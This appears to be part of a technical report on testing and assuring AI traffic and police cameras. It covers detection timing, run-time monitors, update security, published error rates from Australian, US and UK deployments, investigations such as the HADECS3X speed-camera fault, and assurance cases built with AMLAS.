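The best test therefore times the whole chain, from the moment a person steps through a light beam at the edge of the waiting area to the moment the controller receives the request. Testers should do this on a hot day, with a crowd in view and all the camera's other software running. For a limit of one late detection in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials with no late detections, as they do for misses. They can automate most of the trials by replaying video into the unit, as long as some trials include the real lens and sensor.

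### Monitors that watch the model

No test covers everything that will appear in front of a camera over ten years, so many designs add a run-time monitor to flag images or outputs that nobody should rely on. The monitor also makes errors, so buyers need its error rates as much as the model's.

Some monitors flag unfamiliar inputs. Savva and colleagues report that one from GuardAI flagged at least 92% of unfamiliar images and at least 95% of attacked ones, but also about 13% of familiar ones. If one image in 100 on a street were unfamiliar, about 93% of the monitor's alarms would be false.

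Requiring several alarms in a row greatly reduces false switches to a fallback. If a camera records 25 images a second and switches after ten rejections in a row, independent false alarms would trigger the fallback about once a year. An unfamiliar scene would trigger it after about two-thirds of a second on average. On a real street, though, false alarms are not independent, because low sun that causes a false alarm in one image will cause another in the next. The published rates also come from collections of everyday objects, house numbers and weeds, so an operator would have to measure the rates again on its own video.

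GuardAI (2026) reports that another of its monitors reduced the acceptance of attacked inputs by 90% in the best case. Bouhlal and Brust, at the German Aerospace Center, propose an attack monitor that also uses hardware measurements.

Image-quality checks are simpler. The software can measure the sharpness and brightness of something that never moves, such as the edge of a building, and raise an alarm when either falls below a limit. The position of the same edge shows whether the camera has moved. To set the limits, testers can dirty the lens in stages and note when the detector starts to miss people. The alarm should sound before that point.

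Another option is to add a second sensor. If the camera misses one waiting pedestrian in 1,000 and a radar misses one in 50, both would miss one in 50,000 if their errors were independent. Heavy rain or a parked van can affect both sensors, so they will both miss more often than that. In GuardAI's tests on aerial pictures of vehicles, adding an infrared camera raised the detector's mean average precision from 39.9% to 53.3%. With simulated noise, the combination scored 20.9% and the ordinary camera alone 16.2%, so the second sensor helped but left performance far below normal.

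A monitor is only useful if the system responds sensibly to its alarm. At a junction, the controller can return to fixed signal timings, which give every approach and every crossing a green light in turn. People wait longer than necessary, but the signals no longer depend on the camera. The controller should stay in this mode until the images have been good for several minutes, or it may switch back and forth. Testers can cover the lens, unplug the camera and freeze its video, checking each time that the controller changes over within the required 3 seconds. Freezing the video is the most revealing test, because a sharp, familiar picture passes the other checks.

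The monitor also uses the camera's computer, so the timing tests must include it. If it adds 20 milliseconds to every image, that delay counts four times in the budget above.

### Updates and device security

Every software update can change the answers, the timing or both. An upgrade in 2019 caused some English speed cameras to record innocent drivers as speeding. Before releasing an update, the supplier should run the stored images on a real unit, compare the answers with the old version's and repeat the timing test. The operator can then install the update on a few cameras and run the old and new versions on the same video for a week before updating the rest.

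The camera must also reject software that doesn't come from its supplier. The supplier signs each update with a secret key, and the camera checks the signature with a matching public key. With secure boot, it repeats the check every time it starts. A signature proves who issued the software but not that it works, so it doesn't replace the tests. An operator must be able to go back to an old version if an update fails, but an attacker could install an old signed version with a known weakness. The camera should therefore accept only old versions that the supplier still lists as safe.

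The camera uses secret keys to identify itself and sign its records. Sen and Dasgupta recommend keeping these keys in a separate security chip, so that someone who copies the main memory doesn't get them. The same chip can support remote attestation, in which the camera sends a signed statement of the software it is running. This would help a court establish which version was in use on the day of an offence. Many of the smallest processors lack full support for these protections, and the checks take some time and network capacity.

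Deployed cameras often have much simpler weaknesses than those studied in research on hostile images. In 2016, the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of internet-connected devices, many of them cameras and video recorders, by trying factory-set passwords. In early 2025, a security researcher found American number-plate cameras whose wrong settings exposed live video and vehicle records to the open internet. An outside tester can check for both problems in an afternoon, and should also try to open the device, read its memory and install unsigned software.

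New weaknesses will keep appearing after the test. Huckelberry and colleagues note that many small devices are difficult or impossible to update, and Sen and Dasgupta warn that others go unpatched for long periods. An authority that plans to use a camera for ten years should therefore require ten years of security updates in the contract.

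## Error rates of systems in service

After running its cameras for a year, an authority knows how many alerts they raised and usually how staff responded. It seldom knows how many offences, wanted cars or waiting pedestrians the cameras missed, because a miss normally leaves no record. Most published error rates from systems in service therefore concern false alerts. The same number of false alerts can give a high or low rate, depending on whether the authority divides it by the number of alerts, vehicles or faces.

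### From photograph to fine

The Australian states of Queensland and Victoria use cameras to catch drivers who hold phones or don't wear seat belts. Software discards most of the photographs and passes the rest to people. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the numbers at each stage for 2024:

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
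|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the software | 208.4 million | |
| Reviewed by the supplier's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Reviewed by the Queensland Revenue Office | 137,000 | 5.1% |
| Fines, including some later withdrawn | 114,000 | 83% |

The software can assess one photograph for both a phone and a seat belt, so one vehicle can account for two assessments.

About 4% of the assessments that went to human review ended in a fine. Without the reviewers, the state would have issued about 23 unjustified or unprovable fines for every sound one. The software still spares people from looking at 98.7% of the assessments, and the auditors explain that the large number of reviews lets people check more of the software's decisions while its accuracy improves.

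The same figures give a rough measure of how accurate the first human check is. The supplier's reviewers passed 137,000 cases, and the Revenue Office, where two people look at each one, rejected about 23,000 of them, or 17%. If the supplier's staff had made the final decision, those drivers would also have been fined. The figures don't show how many of the remaining 114,000 fines were wrong. Drivers can contest a fine in court, but the statistics don't distinguish those who pay a wrong fine to avoid the trouble from those who were guilty.

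They also do not show how many offences the software missed among the 205.7 million assessments it rejected. If it was wrong in 1 of every 10,000 of those, it missed about 20,600 offences and found roughly 85% of the total. If it was wrong in 1 of every 1,000, it found only about 36%. Queensland's transport department compares the software's results with human assessments every week, which could establish the actual error rate, but the audit gives no figures from these checks.

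*Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (Victorian Auditor-General's Office, 2026) reports that cameras in Victoria photographed 31,437,979 vehicles between July 2023 and September 2025, and police issued 188,493 fines. That is 60 fines per 10,000 vehicles, against 5.5 per 10,000 assessments in Queensland. Even if Queensland's software assessed every vehicle twice, the state's rate would be only 11 per 10,000 vehicles. The totals don't show whether Victorian drivers break these laws more often, police choose sites where more drivers offend, or Victoria's software misses fewer offences.

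The Victorian auditors thought the human review worked well, but they found gaps in the evidence about the software. The responsible department did not verify some of the performance figures that its contractor, Jenoptik, reported about itself. In March 2024 the department approved a software change, which Jenoptik tried on two cameras, but the department has no record of what happened after May. Until a new version went onto all the cameras in December 2025, the department could not be certain which version they were running, so an error rate for that period could not be attributed to a known version.

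### Misread plates in Roseville

Police in Roseville, California, reviewed 1,427 alerts for stolen cars and cars linked to felonies that their number-plate cameras had raised in 2023 and 2024. The cameras had misread the plate in 1,011 cases (71%) and read it correctly in 416, according to the police department. Carscoops' *This City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* draws on police records that Business Insider obtained. One innocent driver's plate triggered at least six of the alerts because the software kept reading a 9 as an 8.

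None of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest. Roseville's rules require a dispatcher to compare the photograph with the listed plate and to ask the agency that listed the car whether it is still wanted. Officers who find the car must read the plate themselves and repeat the number to the dispatcher before stopping anyone.

None of the 1,011 misreads led to a stop, so the 95% upper limit on the share that gets through these checks is about 0.3%, or somewhat more because repeated alerts for one car are not independent. This is unusually good evidence for a human check. But it covers the whole procedure, including cases in which officers never found the car, so it doesn't show how well the dispatchers or the officers do on their own. It also doesn't show how often they wrongly dismissed a correct alert.

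Flock Safety, the supplier, attributes the errors to the installation. Roseville had asked for cameras that see only the rear of vehicles, and the cameras were higher and further from the traffic than Flock usually recommends. The hardware was also old. TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026) reports that the city wanted rear views to avoid recording drivers' faces. Flock's explanation is plausible, because a distant plate covers fewer pixels, but testing it would require the same count from a city with a standard installation. Even if Flock is right, Roseville still got 71% from the cameras it had.

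Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* points out that Flock has at various times claimed an accuracy of 93% to 99%. That claim and Roseville's figure could both be true, because Flock's could refer to all plates, while Roseville's refers only to alerts, most of which can be wrong when few passing cars are wanted. Roseville has not published how many plates its cameras read, so outsiders can't work out the error rate per vehicle. Internal emails also mention wanted cars that the cameras missed altogether, which the 1,427 alerts can't include.

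### Stolen-car records in Los Angeles

An alert can be wrong even when the camera reads the plate correctly. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) examined alerts from August and September 2025. In 161 cases, officers confirmed that the camera had read the plate correctly, but the car turned out not to be stolen. Alerts led to the recovery of 337 stolen vehicles over the same two months, so there was about one such error for every two recoveries.

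The 161 cases that the inspector general counted were alerts, not necessarily stops. An officer can check the record by computer or radio and let the car go, so some of the drivers may never have noticed anything. TechSpot nevertheless reported that police had pulled over 161 innocent people, and 404 Media's *LAPD regularly pulled over innocent people* also treated the alerts as stops. The inspector general mentions late updates only as an example of how a recovered car can stay on the list, and did not count how many of the 161 cases arose that way, though TechSpot called outdated or inaccurate data a primary cause.

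The number of innocent people stopped could be lower or higher than 161, because the records are poor. The cameras inside police cars raised about 50,180 alerts, many duplicated because several police cars were at one scene. Removing duplicates left the inspector general with 5,911 different plates. The recorded outcome for 4,575 of these is "no action taken", which the software also enters when an officer selects nothing. In another 1,182 cases, the recorded action did not match what had happened. The software for roof-mounted cameras doesn't record outcomes.

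The 210.6 million plates that the department's cameras read in the two months are also the wrong denominator for these alerts. That total includes plates read by cameras on roofs, poles and trailers, while the alerts come only from cameras inside the cars.

In 46 of the 68 stops that ended in arrests, officers used high-risk tactics, which generally means drawing their weapons and ordering people out of the car. They may treat an innocent driver the same way after a wrong alert, such as one triggered by a recovered car that is still on the list.

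Roseville counted misreads but did not say how many of its 416 correct readings were of cars that police were no longer looking for. Los Angeles did nearly the opposite, since its review gives no number for misreads. A useful audit would count both misreads and stale records, because they need different remedies: better cameras for misreads and shorter expiry dates for stale records. Entries that Los Angeles police add manually expire after three days, but the county sheriff's stay until someone removes them.

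### Stopped vehicles on English motorways

National Highways' system for detecting stopped vehicles uses radar, but the way it is assessed is a good model for judging cameras because it has public numerical targets and a regulator that checks them. The Office of Rail and Road's *Second annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* describes how staff watch 24 hours of recorded CCTV from each stretch of motorway, note every vehicle that stops, and compare these stops with the radar's alerts. Because staff look for stopped vehicles without relying on the alerts, they can count misses as well as false alerts.

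In December 2022 the system detected 67.5% of stopped vehicles, against a target of 80%, as Highways Magazine's *Smart motorway failings 'simply unacceptable'* (2022) reported. Between 63.8% and 83.5% of its alerts were false, depending on the region, against a target of fewer than 15%. National Highways then changed the software. The table combines the regulator's later results with those in the Office of Rail and Road's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the SRN* (2026).

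| Year | Stretches tested | Events in the test | Detected | Alerts that were false | Average time to alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21 | 564 | 89% | 6% | 12.2 s |
| 2024 | 12 | 476 | 86% | 6% | 12.9 s |
| 2025 | 25 | 926 | 85% | 5% | 16.2 s |

The improvement from 2022 to 2023 is partly due to a change in scoring. From 2023, National Highways excluded every alert that the recorded video could not fully verify, usually because the CCTV camera was pointing elsewhere when the vehicle stopped. This removed 3,286 of 3,850 alerts, or 85%. Alerts were also excluded if the camera turned towards the location and showed an empty lane, because the alert could have been false or the driver could have already left. If one in five of the excluded alerts was false, at least 17% of all alerts would be false, which is above the limit.

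The regulator asked National Highways to show that the software had improved. The company scored three test sites before and after the change, using both the old and new scoring methods, and performance improved under both. This is good evidence of a real improvement, but not of its size across the network. The first results from the three sites were also optimistic. The system detected 91% to 97% of stopped vehicles there, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *ORR welcomes smart motorway technology improvements*, compared with 89% across all 21 stretches later that year.

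Meeting each target separately is also easier than meeting them together. In 2025 the radar detected 786 of 926 stopped vehicles, and 88% of those detections came within 20 seconds. It therefore detected about 692 vehicles, or 75% of all those that stopped, within that time. The system would have failed a requirement to detect 80% of stopped vehicles within 20 seconds.

Some sites perform much worse than the national average. In 2025, six of the 25 stretches missed the detection target. Highways Magazine found that in 2023 one stretch detected only 66% of stopped vehicles, and that the worst result for detection within 20 seconds was 47%. But a one-day test records few events at each site, so each site's result is imprecise. One stretch of the M1 detected 76% of 29 vehicles in 2025, which is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 88%. That stretch missed the target three years running,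 which is stronger evidence than any single failure, although National Highways blamed different equipment faults for the first two.

A single day of testing also can't show the effect of weather or season, which is a serious limitation for video detection at junctions. A field evaluation should compare the camera's requests for a green light with a person's review of the video or with detections from a wire loop buried in the road. It should count missed and false requests separately for day, night, dry and wet conditions, which takes months. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a miss rate of 3% on wet nights from 1% on dry days, evaluators need about 770 waits in each condition. At a crossing that 20 people use on a wet night, that means nearly 40 wet nights.

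### Faces in the crowd

Police figures on live face recognition usually give the number of faces scanned and the number of false alerts. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, with a false-alert rate of 0.0003%. Officers did not stop four of the 10 people falsely flagged and spoke briefly to the other six, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. The force made 962 arrests after deployments in the same period. If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, about 99% or more of the alerts were correct.

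British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a note by the campaign group Big Brother Watch on a newspaper story. The false alert rate per face is close to the Metropolitan Police's rate of about 1 in 300,000, but the error rate per alert was 100%, based on a single alert. The lack of correct alerts may mean that nobody on the watchlist passed through the stations, or that the cameras missed them.

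Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Sussex Police called its system "100 percent" accurate after 61 correct alerts from 180,000 faces. The system could produce 61 correct alerts in a row even if up to about 5% of its alerts were wrong in the long run. The accuracy figure also excludes people on the watchlist whom the cameras failed to recognise.

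Even the count of correct alerts depends on who judges them correct. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) separates "confirmed" from "unconfirmed" true alerts. On 29 December 2025, for example, cameras in the city centre scanned 34,400 faces and raised 11 alerts, of which the force lists ten as confirmed, one as unconfirmed and none as false. An unconfirmed true alert is presumably one that officers believed without establishing who the person was, so some could be false alerts that nobody discovered. The register also has no column for misses.

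Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts concerned people from black ethnic backgrounds. The force said that the sample was very small and that no imbalance was statistically significant, but the second claim is hard to accept without more data. If 40% of the people scanned had been black, and everyone had faced the same risk, the chance of eight or more of the ten alerts concerning black people would be about 1.2%. That chance reaches 5% only if about half the people scanned were black. The make-up of the watchlist could explain some of the imbalance, because false matches tend to occur between people of the same ethnicity. If so, the force would know where to look for a remedy, but the black passers-by would still have faced a higher risk.

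In a rare street test of how often live facial recognition misses people, University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past cameras Essex Police was using, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The system identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist at the force's threshold of 55, as Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports. The National Physical Laboratory found an identification rate of 89% for the same supplier's software at the same threshold.

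Chance can't explain a gap that large, since even 100 independent passes would give a margin of error of only about ten percentage points. The laboratory replayed video from its 2022 trial, whereas the Cambridge figure comes from Essex's own cameras, positions and crowds. The Cambridge figure is therefore the better guide to what the force's installation could do at the time. At that rate, a person on the list had roughly an even chance of walking past unnoticed.

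Both studies found that the software recognised black men on the watchlist most reliably. The difference was statistically significant in the Cambridge study but not in the laboratory's, according to Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026). A record of false alerts would not show this difference, because it concerns which wanted people the system misses.

Essex Police paused its deployments and resumed them in April 2026. It has since scanned 353,000 faces without a false match, according to a company announcement in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. The laboratory estimated one false alert per 5,700 people with a watchlist of 18,000, a rate that would produce about 62 false alerts in that many scans. The force may use a much shorter watchlist, and the laboratory's estimate was uncertain because it rested on three people.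 Operators may also have dismissed some false alerts before anyone recorded them. Outsiders could judge between these explanations if the force published the length of its watchlist and every alert its software raised.

### How to estimate the misses

To estimate how many offences phone and seat-belt cameras miss, the operator can check a random sample of the images that the software rejected. Misses are rare, so reviewers would spend most of their time on images that show no offence. They can use that time better if the operator groups the rejected images by the software's confidence score and samples a larger share of those it nearly flagged.

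Suppose a programme photographs 10 million vehicles a year, and its reviewers confirm 5,000 offences among the images that the software flags. The operator samples the other 9.9 million images as follows:

| Software's score | Rejected images | Images checked | Offences found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 100,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Middling | 900,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 360 |
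| Very low | 8.9 million | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

The software found 5,000 offences and missed an estimated 1,360, which gives a recall of about 79%. The estimate is weakest in the last row, because finding no offences in 10,000 images is compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 10,000. That rate would mean another 2,670 misses and reduce recall to 55%. The operator can reduce this uncertainty by checking more images from that group, or by running another supplier's software on it and checking the images flagged. Two reviewers who each spend five seconds per image would need about 56 hours between them to check the 20,000 images.

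As in any labelled test, the reviewers shouldn't know what the software decided, so the operator should mix in some images that the software flagged. The sample should cover every site, with extra images from night and bad weather.

Privacy rules affect when an operator can do the check but need not prevent it. Victoria requires images that the software rejects to be deleted within 24 hours, but allows the department and Jenoptik to keep images for up to six months when they need them for monitoring. An operator there could draw the sample every day and set a deletion date for each image. The department got into trouble for keeping some images longer than six months, including ones it was using to assess the software's accuracy.

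At a crossing, the operator should sample periods of video instead of single images, because a miss means failing to detect someone for their whole wait. For plate readers, police can put their own cars' plates on a test list and use the cars' location records to see how often the cars passed a camera without triggering an alert. Testing face watchlists requires volunteers, as in Essex, because nobody knows which wanted people walked past. Sending 20 volunteers past the cameras twice at each of 20 ordinary deployments would give 800 passes in the light and crowds police normally work in.

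Service records often give only the final outcome, so reviewers' errors are hard to see. An authority should record the software's decision, each reviewer's decision and the final outcome separately. It can also test reviewers during ordinary work by adding known false alerts to the queue. If reviewers reject all of 300 such alerts, they probably let through less than 1% of alerts of that kind. The test is most important where the software is rarely wrong. Queensland's first reviewers expect errors because they reject 95% of what they see, but an officer whose last 61 alerts were all correct has much less reason to doubt the next one.

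## Investigations of failures in service

An error can be too rare to stand out in yearly totals yet have a single cause that engineers could have removed. Some English motorway cameras had such an error for at least four years. Between 2021 and 2025 they flagged vehicles about 6 million times, and about 2,650 of these activations (1 in 2,300) were wrong. The error was discovered after a driver contested a speeding case on the M5.

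### Cameras out of step with the signs

The HADECS3X cameras enforce variable speed limits, which National Highways adjusts to suit the traffic and displays on electronic signs. To record an offence correctly, the system needs the vehicle's speed, its number plate and the limit that applied to that driver. Identifying that limit depends on the sign as well as the camera, and on exactly when the sign changed.

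*Variable speed limits*, a page by Highways England (now National Highways), explains that the equipment films the sign, reads the limit and stores a picture of it. After the limit changes, the police wait a minimum time before enforcing the new one. This grace period is 10 seconds, according to *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!*, a commentary by the law firm Irwin Mitchell. At 60 mph a car covers about 270 metres in that time, and drivers should be able to see the sign from at least 300 metres away.

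After an upgrade that began in 2019, the speed cameras and speed limit signs were sometimes slightly out of sync. The transport minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament in *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network* that some drivers had too little time to respond to a new limit, and that cameras recorded others as speeding when the limit had already changed.

A made-up example shows how a short delay could have both effects. Suppose the limit drops from 60 to 50 mph, and the camera registers the change five seconds before the sign shows it. The grace period then ends only five seconds after drivers can first see the new limit. A driver who is 140 metres from the sign when it changes reaches it 5.2 seconds later, and if they are still doing 60, the camera records an offence. Now suppose the limit rises from 50 to 60 and the camera registers the change five seconds after the sign shows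 it. During those five seconds, the camera will record an offence by a driver doing a lawful 58.

In both examples the camera measures the speed and reads the plate correctly. The fault lay in the link between the camera and the sign. Lord Hendy, another transport minister, attributed the fault to "the interaction of two systems" in a debate (Hansard, 2026).

The police also examine the evidence before deciding whether to prosecute, according to the government's guidance page *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*. But a photograph of a sign showing 50 doesn't reveal that the sign showed 60 five seconds earlier. Reviewers had a better chance of catching the opposite error, because a correctly timed photograph would show the higher limit. This may be one reason some of the wrong activations never led to a penalty.

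### From the upgrade to the revocation

In January 2026 the government appointed Tracey Westall, a non-executive director of the Department for Transport, to review the case. The review was therefore independent of National Highways but not of the department responsible for it. The department's *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue* (2026) sets out the terms of reference, which included how National Highways had checked its suppliers' development and testing. *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026), a blog post sharply critical of National Highways, quotes the review's main findings.

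| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The camera upgrade begins |
| January 2025 | National Highways first hears of a problem |
| 10 September 2025 | National Highways tells the department about a fault on the M5, following the driver's challenge |
| 13 October 2025 | Ministers learn that the fault is national |
| 17 October 2025 | National Highways tells its supplier to stop sending variable-limit data to the police |
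| 15 December 2025 | National Highways announces the fault and a fix |
| 17 November 2026 | The government publishes the review and announces that the cameras have lost their type approval |

The review found 10 missed opportunities to deal with the problem between the first warning and the public announcement. The reasons it gave included limited use of data, wrong assumptions about the cause and scale, and "voices not heard". If the errors continued at their average rate, the cameras produced roughly 400 more wrong activations between January 2025 and the day the data stopped.

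The remedy also affected far more cases than the fault had. Police chiefs told the forces concerned to cancel prosecutions in progress, whether or not the fault had affected them. Forces cancelled tens of thousands of speed awareness courses and dropped thousands of fixed penalties and prosecutions, although most of the drivers had presumably been speeding. The error occurred in fewer than 0.1% of activations, but the other records were unusable too because there was no quick way to tell which were sound.

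The fix took much longer than its announcement suggested. In December 2025, National Highways' press release *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) described a data check that would prevent further wrong prosecutions. Ten months later, the roads minister, Justin Madders, said a solution was still "undergoing thorough testing", in an answer quoted in Ames's *Speed camera go-slow continues* (2026).

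In November, Madders told Parliament that testing had found another possible fault from the same 2019 upgrade, which could affect how the cameras activate in specific circumstances. The Home Office revoked the type approval, which in effect made the cameras unusable for catching speeding drivers (Jervis, 2026, *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined*). National Highways then moved to end its use of the cameras for enforcement under its contract with the supplier, Verra Mobility. Equally thorough testing in 2019 might have found both problems before the upgraded cameras recorded any drivers.

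### How testers could have found it

An ordinary site trial would probably have missed the fault. Each of the 154 cameras produced a wrong activation about once every 100 days on average, so a month-long trial at one site had about a one-in-four chance of including one, and somebody would also have had to recognise it as wrong.

A strict limit on the overall error rate would not have helped either. If 50,000 vehicles a day passed each camera, the cameras wrongly flagged about one vehicle in 5 million, well within the worked red-light camera requirement's limit of one wrong fine per million lawful crossings. The requirement for speed cameras needs a separate limit for the seconds around each change of speed limit, just as the crossing needed one for night and rain.

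Checking only activations in those seconds also makes the fault much easier to find. Suppose each sign changes 20 times a day, and every wrong activation falls within 15 seconds before or after a change. These periods make up 0.7% of the day. If activations were spread evenly over the day, about 1 in 16 of those near a change would be wrong, and an inspector would need to check only 46 of them for a 95% chance of finding an error. An inspector choosing at random from all activations would need to check about 6,800.

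The most direct evidence would have come from testing the link between the sign and the camera. Without any traffic, testers can change the sign repeatedly and use an independent clock to record when the new limit appears and when the camera starts to apply it. Checking for a delay that affects one change in 1,000 requires 3,000 changes, which take 25 hours at one every 30 seconds. Some runs should change many signs at once, because a busy network may cause delays that would not occur with a single sign on a test bench. Testers should also repeat the test after every upgrade to the camera or the sign.

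Service records could have exposed the fault as well, but two organisations held them. National Highways kept a log of its sign settings, and the police held the camera evidence, which the company could not access, according to Highways England's page. The page also describes the logs as less accurate and reliable than the evidence from the approved cameras. That may be true in general, but it is a poor reason not to compare the two. If a camera applies a limit of 50 when the log shows 60, someone should find out which is wrong. A routine comparison after the upgrade could have found such cases within months.

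### Empty seats in Athens

Recognition errors are usually easier to spot, because a reviewer can see them in the picture. In spring 2026 Greece tried out eight AI cameras around Athens. Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts* cites leaked figures showing that the cameras produced about 13,000 cases in April and May. Police reviewed 5,500 of these and accepted 400, or 7%. Carscoops gives an approval rate of 3%, which counts the 7,500 unreviewed cases as rejected.

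Even the 7% is a misleading measure of the software, because police rejected 3,800 cases for a legal reason. The cameras had calculated drivers' average speed between two points, and Greek law had no provision for fining people on that basis. Those measurements could all have been accurate. A lawyer reviewing the requirements could have found the legal problem before the cameras went into use.

The other 1,300 rejected cases concerned phones, seat belts and similar offences, and in these the software did make recognition errors. It mistook dark objects for phones, and it reported drivers who were vaping or changing gear as using a phone. It missed seat belts against dark shirts. In several cases it reported a passenger without a seat belt when the passenger seat was empty.

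If all 400 accepted cases were of this kind, the software was right in at most 24% of such cases. That is still higher than the 5% that passed the first human review in Queensland, where people check each case before fining a driver. Carscoops reports that some drivers in Athens received automated notices, but also that officers screen cases before issuing tickets, so it is unclear how many of these errors reached drivers.

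The reviewers discovered the errors within weeks, and a labelled test could have found them before the launch. Any test on ordinary traffic would include hundreds of empty passenger seats, but testers would have to seek out vapes, dark shirts and unusual shadows, and report the false-alert rate for each separately.

The Greek transport ministry gives a much more favourable account. It says that authorities confirmed 2,453 fines between late March and late May, drivers objected to 420, and officials accepted 52 of the objections (12%). This is weak evidence of accuracy, because it covers only fines that had already passed review and drivers who chose to object. Most of the successful objections concerned medical emergencies, where the camera had probably recorded the driver's actions correctly but not the reason for them. The same problem arises when drivers enter an emergency lane to let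 an ambulance pass. A test that only compares the software's output with what is visible in the picture would not count these cases as errors, so the authority needs reviewers who can consider the circumstances and a simple way for drivers to explain them.

### A cancelled gun alert in Maryland

In October 2025, camera software at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a crisp packet for a gun. The school district's security staff checked the picture and cancelled the alert. But the principal didn't know about the cancellation and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Armed officers handcuffed a 16-year-old pupil, searched him and found no weapon.

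The police discovered the recognition error within minutes, but only after pointing guns at a child. Testers could have measured how often the software makes this kind of error by showing it people holding phones, umbrellas and snacks. A lower error rate would have made the incident less likely, but the people reviewing the alert had already caught this error. Communication failed between the people who cancelled the alert and the person who acted on it. This was a fault in a link between two parts that can each pass their own tests, as was the delay between the HADECS3X cameras and the signs.

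The school could have exposed this failure in a rehearsal by sending a false alert through the whole chain, having the reviewers cancel it, and checking whether everyone who received the alert also received the cancellation. Repeating the rehearsal with the principal away from their desk would have been useful, because a cancellation can't stop the response if it appears on a screen nobody is watching.

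### How much a case can show

These investigations show that particular failures are possible, but not how common they are. The HADECS3X case shows that an approved camera can have a timing fault for years without anyone acting on it, but not how many other approved cameras have one. The count of 2,650 covers only one known fault and the period since 2021. National Highways could make that count because it knew what to look for, and further testing then pointed to something else.

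The scale of one failure is also a poor guide to the scale of the next. Cunningham (2026), drawing on the state auditor's work, reported in *C&AG* in September that faults in two fixed cameras in Ireland had invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences. That is an average of more than 1,350 per camera, compared with about 17 wrong activations per camera from the English fault.

Investigators who rely on complaints hear of few missed detections, and even wrongly accused drivers have reasons not to complain. On its page, Highways England encouraged people to take a speed awareness course if the police offered one. It warned that those who went to court and lost could face a larger fine, more penalty points and court costs, and that it would probably refuse requests for its records of sign settings. An innocent driver could reasonably decide that taking the course was safer.

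The number of known failures therefore depends partly on how hard people look for them. In the Lords debate, a peer asked how the government audits the cameras that councils use to enforce traffic rules. Hendy said there was an audit process but could not describe it in detail. Until someone can describe that process, a lack of published failures is weak evidence that the cameras work properly.

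## Joining the evidence in an assurance case

A supplier can have good test results, timing logs, a security report and a year of service records for a camera and still not have shown that a crossing is safe. Somebody also has to explain, in an assurance case, how these findings together support that conclusion and what must be true for them to do so. Engineers usually call the assurance case a safety case when the conclusion concerns safety.

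### Claims, evidence and doubts

An assurance case starts with a claim about the whole system. The developers divide this claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support directly. For example, a test on labelled night video might support the sub-claim that a camera detects people on a crossing after dark. Using the test this way assumes that the video resembles what the camera records at that crossing at night.

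A defeater is a reason why the argument might fail. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) call a defeater undercutting when the evidence is too weak for the claim or doesn't bear on it, for instance if all the night video came from a better-lit street. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a recording in which the camera failed to detect someone.

Developers often draw the argument in goal structuring notation, which originated at the University of York in the 1990s. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) lists its main elements as goals, strategies, solutions, contexts, assumptions and justifications. A goal is a claim, a solution is a piece of evidence, and a strategy explains how a goal breaks down into smaller ones. In part of a diagram, for example, the goal might be that traffic waits while anybody is on the crossing, with the plan of the junction as context.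 The strategy might be to argue separately about detecting people, informing the signal controller and handling faults, with the night test as the solution for detecting people. A diamond under a goal means that the developers haven't finished that part.

### AMLAS

The University of York also produced AMLAS, a six-stage method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned model. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*.

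In the first stage of AMLAS, the developers work out which of the system's safety requirements depend on the model. If a second sensor also protects pedestrians, they may need to show less about the model. They assume that the system's requirements are correct and record that assumption, which the safety case for the whole system must support. In the second stage, they translate the requirements into something they can measure in an image. "Identify pedestrians" becomes, among other things, a rule that the box the model draws may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person.

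The third stage concerns data. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a road-sign reader that must handle 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, or 16,856 combinations. Few developers could collect images of every combination, but they have to find the gaps and explain why the missing images don't matter. Developers use one set of images to build the model and another for their own tests. A third set is kept for verification, and the developers never see it. The people who collect this set look for realistic ways to make the model fail.

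The developers then train candidate models, choose one and record their reasons. In the fifth stage, people independent of the developers verify the model using the hidden images, mathematical proof, or both. Finally, engineers install it on the real hardware, test the complete system, and monitor whether the assumptions still hold in use. A failure at any stage can send the work back to an earlier one.

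The last stage also covers how the system handles the model's errors. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that is right in 80% of images, within a system that uses the majority result from several images. With five images and independent errors, the majority would be right 94% of the time. If the errors always occurred together, it would be right only 80% of the time, so the developers need evidence about how often errors occur together.

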